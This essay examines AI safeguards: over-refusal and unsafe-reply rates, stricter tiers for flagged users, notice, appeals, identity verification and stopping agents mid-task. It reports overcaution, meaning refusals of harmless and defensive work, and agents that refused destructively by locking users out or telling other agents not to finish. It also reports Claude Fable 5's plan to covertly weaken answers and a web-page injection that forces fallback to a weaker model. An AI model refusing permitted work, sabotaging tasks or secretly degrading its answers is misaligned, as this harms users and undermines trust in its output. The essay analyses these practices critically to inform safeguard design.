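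GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1% of harmless requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5, but it gave unsafe replies to 5.7% of severe requests, up from 4.2%. OpenAI called the increase in unsafe replies a slight regression. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how much worse an unsafe reply is than refusing a harmless request, and for severe biology requests it could be thousands of times worse. The monitors would catch many of the unsafe replies, though, so the increase probably mattered less than it appears from the scores.

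The change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was a better tradeoff. Over-refusals fell from 30.4% to 8.3%, while safety on severe requests hardly changed. Much of GPT-5.4's caution evidently gave no protection against severe requests.

For Astra, OpenAI claims a "Pareto improvement", meaning that the model handles unsafe requests more safely and also refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI bases this claim on a broad set of difficult conversations from real use. The claim doesn't hold for biology, where over-refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%, which OpenAI acknowledges as a slight regression. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts behind the scores, so a handful of prompts might account for the difference. However, SecureBio's test of the safeguarded system also found a rise in wrongful refusals. Astra is probably somewhat more likely than its predecessor to refuse harmless biology questions, in exchange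 for a large gain in safety.

OpenAI also warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's high jailbreak scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, including legitimate requests.

### A test for flagged users

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published an over-refusal rate for flagged users alone. Astra's score at the stricter biology boundary measures only safety, and a model that refused every request could score even better. Overall over-refusal rates are no substitute because flagged users get different settings and ask different questions.

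A developer could measure the over-refusal rate by replaying requests from flagged accounts. It would draw one request at random from each of about 900 accounts, choosing only requests that experts consider permissible under the standard policy. The experts shouldn't know which accounts are flagged, so the developer should mix in requests from ordinary users. At least two experts should rate each request, and the developer should report how often they disagreed.

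The developer would then run every request under both the standard and the stricter settings. The stricter run has to reproduce everything a flagged user would meet, including the trained boundary, the more sensitive monitor and the earlier conversations that the monitor reads. Without those conversations, the test would miss false alarms that arise only when a harmless request follows something suspicious. With 900 requests, the developer could measure a 30% blocking rate to within about three percentage points. The difference between the two blocking rates is the increase an innocent user faces because of the flag. The developer could also run ordinary users' requests under both settings to see how much of the total over-refusal comes from the settings and how much from the kind of work flagged users do.

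Whole tasks need a separate test. The developer could place test accounts in the stricter tier and have agents do ordinary jobs, such as updating a library or checking a program for flaws, with several hundred tool calls in each run. It would record how many runs a safeguard interrupted, how far each interrupted run had got, and whether a user could still finish the job. If none of 300 independent runs were interrupted, the true interruption rate would probably be below 1%.

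The same accounts should also attempt harmful tasks, to fill in the first column of the table. Without that column, readers can't tell whether a tier that rarely refuses innocent users also fails to stop harmful tasks. Publishing the three percentages for each tier wouldn't reveal to attackers what triggers a flag or how to avoid one.

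## Notice, appeal and verification for flagged users

A user can't contest a stricter tier without knowing about it. OpenAI hasn't said whether it tells Astra users that their accounts are under the more conservative boundary. One step it may take is prompting the user to apply for trusted access, which would at least hint at the restriction.

OpenAI has been more open about GPT-5.6. After an account sends many risky-looking requests, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on everything that account sends to the two larger models, including requests unrelated to security or biology. The user sees a message that the request needs additional safety checks, but can't tell from it whether the request or the account's recent history triggered them. An older message, which some app versions may still show, was more informative, telling users that their conversations had "multiple flags for possible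 cybersecurity risk".

### Silence or notice

An attacker can learn from a notice what raises a flag. If the notice arrives a minute after a suspicious request, the attacker knows which request to change and can try variations on spare accounts until no notice appears. Withholding notice also keeps a suspected attacker on an account that investigators are already watching.

However, an attacker can often detect a strict tier without being told about it. Suppose the standard boundary refuses 2% of borderline requests and the stricter one refuses 20%, as in the earlier example of the security researcher. An attacker sends the same 30 borderline requests from the suspect account and from a new one. The suspect account has a 96% chance of at least three refusals, and the new one has about a 2% chance. The test carries some risk for the attacker because the requests may count against both accounts.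 An honest user with one account has nothing to compare it with and will probably conclude that the model is cautious with everyone.

Honest users who aren't told they have been flagged can't correct the mistake, and they can't tell how far to trust the model's answers. The second problem is worse when the system weakens an answer than when it refuses, because users can see a refusal even if they don't know the reason, but they may rely on a deliberately poor answer.

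### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried silent weakening in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. According to a paragraph in the 319-page system card, Anthropic would limit how useful Fable's answers were on frontier model development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Fable would still answer these requests, and users would not be told about the limit. Cybersecurity and biology requests, by contrast, openly fell back to a weaker model. Anthropic estimated that the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

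Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called any model that secretly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was obstructing elsewhere. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also feared academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably.

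The figure of 0.03% of requests understates the problem because a researcher who got a poor answer about training code couldn't tell whether Anthropic had held the model back or the model had made a mistake. Every answer on the subject became doubtful, including those Anthropic hadn't affected.

Anthropic backed down the day after the launch. It said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 every time, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for originally choosing a hidden safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. It believed that a hidden one could be ready sooner and target a narrower set of requests, with very few false positives. It called the original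 choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

The explanation is plausible, and openness may have led to the extra false positives that Anthropic warned of. But visible mistakes are easier to fix. That same week, Fable fell back to the weaker model when asked "What is protein?" Understanding AI could report the error because the fallback was visible, and a day or so later Fable answered the question normally.

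Notice doesn't settle whether a restriction is justified. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals altogether.

The dispute is only a partial guide to risk flags, because the restriction depended on the subject of a request and not on the user. Anthropic didn't have to suspect anyone, and there was no individual decision to appeal. When an account is flagged, the developer has somewhat more reason to stay silent, since a notice would reveal its suspicion to the user. It also has more reason to notify the user, because a mistaken flag would keep affecting their later tasks.

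### What to tell a flagged user

A notice can keep most of its value without revealing what triggered the flag. A developer could tell users which subject the restriction covers, what has changed, when the developer will review it and how to appeal. It could withhold the score, the threshold, the exact requests that counted and any link to other accounts. Sending notices at a fixed time each day, instead of immediately, would make it harder for users to connect the flag to a particular request.

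If a human investigator has specific evidence of a serious attack, the developer could reasonably delay notifying the user for a fixed period, with a second person's approval. Even then, the developer should refuse or block requests rather than secretly give worse answers, since the user may be innocent.

A notice also has to reach the person who needs it. In early 2026 OpenAI sent some suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the weaker GPT-5.2. At first, only a test version of the command-line tool displayed a message when this happened, and OpenAI promised to add it to the other apps within days. API customers could see in their logs which model had answered. For an agent that runs overnight, such a record is more useful than a message on a screen. The developer should mark every affected reply so that software can detect it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June even professional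 testers couldn't readily tell which model was answering under Fable 5's name.

### How users appeal

Anthropic's appeal process depends on the penalty. A banned user has to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and can usually still export data. A user who has received a warning can send an email, and a member of a paused organization can click a button to request a review. Anthropic says replies are taking longer than normal.

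Cybersecurity restrictions on the API last seven days, and a customer who wants access back sooner can contact OpenAI's support staff. OpenAI can't yet reverse the complete blocks it places on individual safety identifiers, currently for biology or chemistry, so a user blocked by mistake stays blocked.

The blocked person may not be OpenAI's customer. Someone using a hospital's app, for example, would depend on the hospital to tell them about the block and to appeal it. A developer should be able to reverse permanent blocks before it starts using them.

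It is also hard for users to write an appeal when they don't know what they are accused of. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a post on OpenAI's forum, horiyuko157 describes getting a warning after ordinary work on web pages. A reply suggested that an automated system might have mistaken a web-page editor for misuse, but said only a manual review could confirm the cause. In another thread, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, sergeykomlev asks OpenAI for warnings that developers can learn from. A participant there reported that the only answer to an appeal was that the decision stood. These complaints come from people with an interest in the outcome, so they don't show how often appeals fail.

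### What appeal figures can't show

Anthropic has published ban and appeal totals for every half-year since its *Platform Security* (2025) report:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
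| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic reversed about 0.12% of its bans, or 3.3% of those that users appealed. Estimating the share of bans that were wrong would also require knowing how many wrongly banned users appealed, and how many of those appeals the reviewers got right.

Very different error rates could have produced the same 1,700 reversals. If 90% of wrongly banned people appealed and reviewers recognized 90% of the mistakes, there were about 2,100 wrongful bans, or 0.14% of all bans. If only 10% appealed and reviewers recognized 25% of the mistakes, there were 68,000, or 4.7%. Both calculations assume that every reversal corrected a real mistake.

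The share of appeals that succeed doesn't show what share of bans were mistaken, because people who appeal aren't typical of everyone banned. An operator with thousands of fraudulent accounts may abandon them all, or appeal every ban automatically in the hope that a few succeed. The share of successful appeals tripled in early 2026, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or banned a different mix of accounts.

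A random audit would give a better estimate of the error rate. If reviewers who hadn't seen the original decisions examined 1,000 randomly chosen bans, they could measure a 5% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, not counting their own mistakes. The developer should sample each reason for banning separately. Otherwise, the sample might consist mostly of bans for using Claude from an unsupported country and include too few of the much rarer bans for suspected cyberattacks.

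None of these totals covers milder restrictions, such as more sensitive filters. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) doesn't supply the missing figures, because it covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under that law. A developer with risk tiers should publish how many people entered each tier, how many appealed and how many got out.

### What verification asks of people

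Vetting is another way for a flagged user to recover access. When OpenAI restricted accounts using GPT-5.3-Codex, users could get the model back by joining the company's trusted access program. Anthropic introduced an identity check in July 2026 for what it called a "small subset of users" whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

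Access for advanced security work requires more. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three levels since October:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Main evidence | Verified identity and a description of the work | Proof of security work, such as certifications, credited discoveries or test reports | Proof of authority to test critical systems |
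| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Anthropic requires everyone in the program to allow data retention, although organizations with an existing exemption can keep that exemption for internal work. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies, digital IDs, student cards and temporary paper documents. The company Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. The system turns the selfie into a template of the person's face, which may count as biometric data under some US state laws. If this data leaks, people can't change their faces as they would a password. The Next Web reports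 an earlier security incident in which about 2,500 files connected with Persona were accessible on a US government-authorized server.

Besides its age and region limits, OpenAI asks individuals for a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification. OpenAI also removed access for some users who had already passed, after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologized and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

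These conditions exclude people without accepted documents, teenagers learning security, users of free plans, and researchers who must keep their identity or a client's data private. They also favor people with a public record of work. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic blocked in the morning and approved about three hours later. It concludes from the early approvals that published work tied to a specific organization mattered most. Checking for such work is sensible, but a capable newcomer won't have any.

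In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had held access since April says their work email address was not eligible under OpenAI's new security requirements. They created a personal account and passed the identity check, but then got a message that they were unverified or ineligible, without being told which.

Approval may not reduce refusals from the model the user wanted. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reported that Daybreak Blue greatly increased the amount of security work Astra would complete. But OpenAI now applies its standard safeguards to Astra under Daybreak Blue, except in organizations that also have Daybreak Red. Individuals can't apply for Red, so an independent researcher has to use another model, such as GPT-6 Sol, to get fewer refusals.

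Refusing to verify is weak evidence of guilt. In the example with 1,000,000 accounts, a detector flagged 90 misusers and about 5,000 innocent people. Suppose 60% of the innocent people complete an identity check, and 10% of the misusers pass it with borrowed or forged documents. About 2,000 innocent people and 81 misusers would still be flagged, so about 96% of those remaining would be innocent. A developer shouldn't treat a missing ID as grounds for a ban, and should offer another way to clear a flag, such as human review or an expiry date.

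### Defenders who lose time

Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security group Talos, that refusals now hurt defenders more than attackers. When a model won't help take apart a piece of malware, an analyst has to do it by hand, possibly while an attack is under way. Attackers can use open-weight models that rarely refuse. Switching to one of these models, GLM-5.2, during the July break-in delayed Hugging Face's response, and most companies have less experience running such models than Hugging Face does.

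Developers accept part of this complaint. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that the safeguards would create "more friction than we ultimately intend", and presented wider access through Daybreak as the remedy. In August Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 was available in its security product. It also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and plans to expand verification.

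The strength of the complaint depends on the task. If an open model can analyze the malware just as well, refusing delays the defender and gives the public little protection. The complaint is much weaker for finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems, because an attacker who has to use a weaker model for that work loses some capability. Open models may still lag on the hardest attacks even if, as Bianco believes, they have closed most of the gap in reasoning.

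Vetting is too slow to help much with an emergency that has already begun. A two-day wait is long during a break-in, and access to Mythos through a cloud provider starts about five business days after approval. Security teams should apply in advance, test which of their routine tasks the model refuses, and have another model ready. Developers could also give approved organizations an emergency contact who can lift a mistaken restriction within minutes.

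### Stopping an agent without doing damage

When a restriction takes effect during an agent's task, the agent should stop and tell the user, not punish them. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) gives examples of agents that locked people out of their own systems or left notes telling other agents not to finish the work. According to hadad, the provider can ban a user or contact the authorities, but the agent shouldn't make those decisions itself.

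Security is a particularly strong reason to give flagged users notice, appeal and verification. If an agent locks out users who appear to be attackers, an attacker can make an innocent user look guilty by planting a suspicious file or sending an email. A false alarm while an agent is maintaining a hospital's records could leave doctors without them. But serious criminals can run the agent in an isolated environment where it can't harm them.

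Attackers can also exploit automatic fallback by putting text about hacking in a web page, which triggers the safeguards and hands the task to an older model that is easier to manipulate. When the suspicious content comes from a tool result rather than the user, stopping the task is safer than falling back.

OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behavior offers a partial model for a safe stop. It can pause an agent, and in some products the user can then read an explanation, review the agent's actions and decide whether to continue. A task run through the API ends instead. OpenAI's privacy commitments sometimes prevent it from giving a detailed explanation, but business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. Letting the user decide makes sense when the agent may have exceeded its instructions. When misuse is suspected, someone else has to review the action, since a malicious user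 would approve it.

An agent stopped halfway through a job also needs to be able to clean up, as in the four-tier design. The system can let harmless operations in progress finish, then allow a short list of clean-up steps, such as restoring a saved copy or shutting down a rented server. The customer should set that list before the run begins, because an agent that could choose its own steps might help an attacker by deleting logs.

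The final message should list what the agent finished, what it undid and what is still running, and explain why the run was stopped and how to appeal. It should also include an error code, so that the customer's software doesn't keep retrying the blocked request and add to the evidence against the account. OpenAI can return such an error mid-reply to customers whose data it doesn't retain, so their software should discard any half-written tool call instead of running it. Developers can test this by interrupting harmless runs at random points and checking whether the user's files still work.
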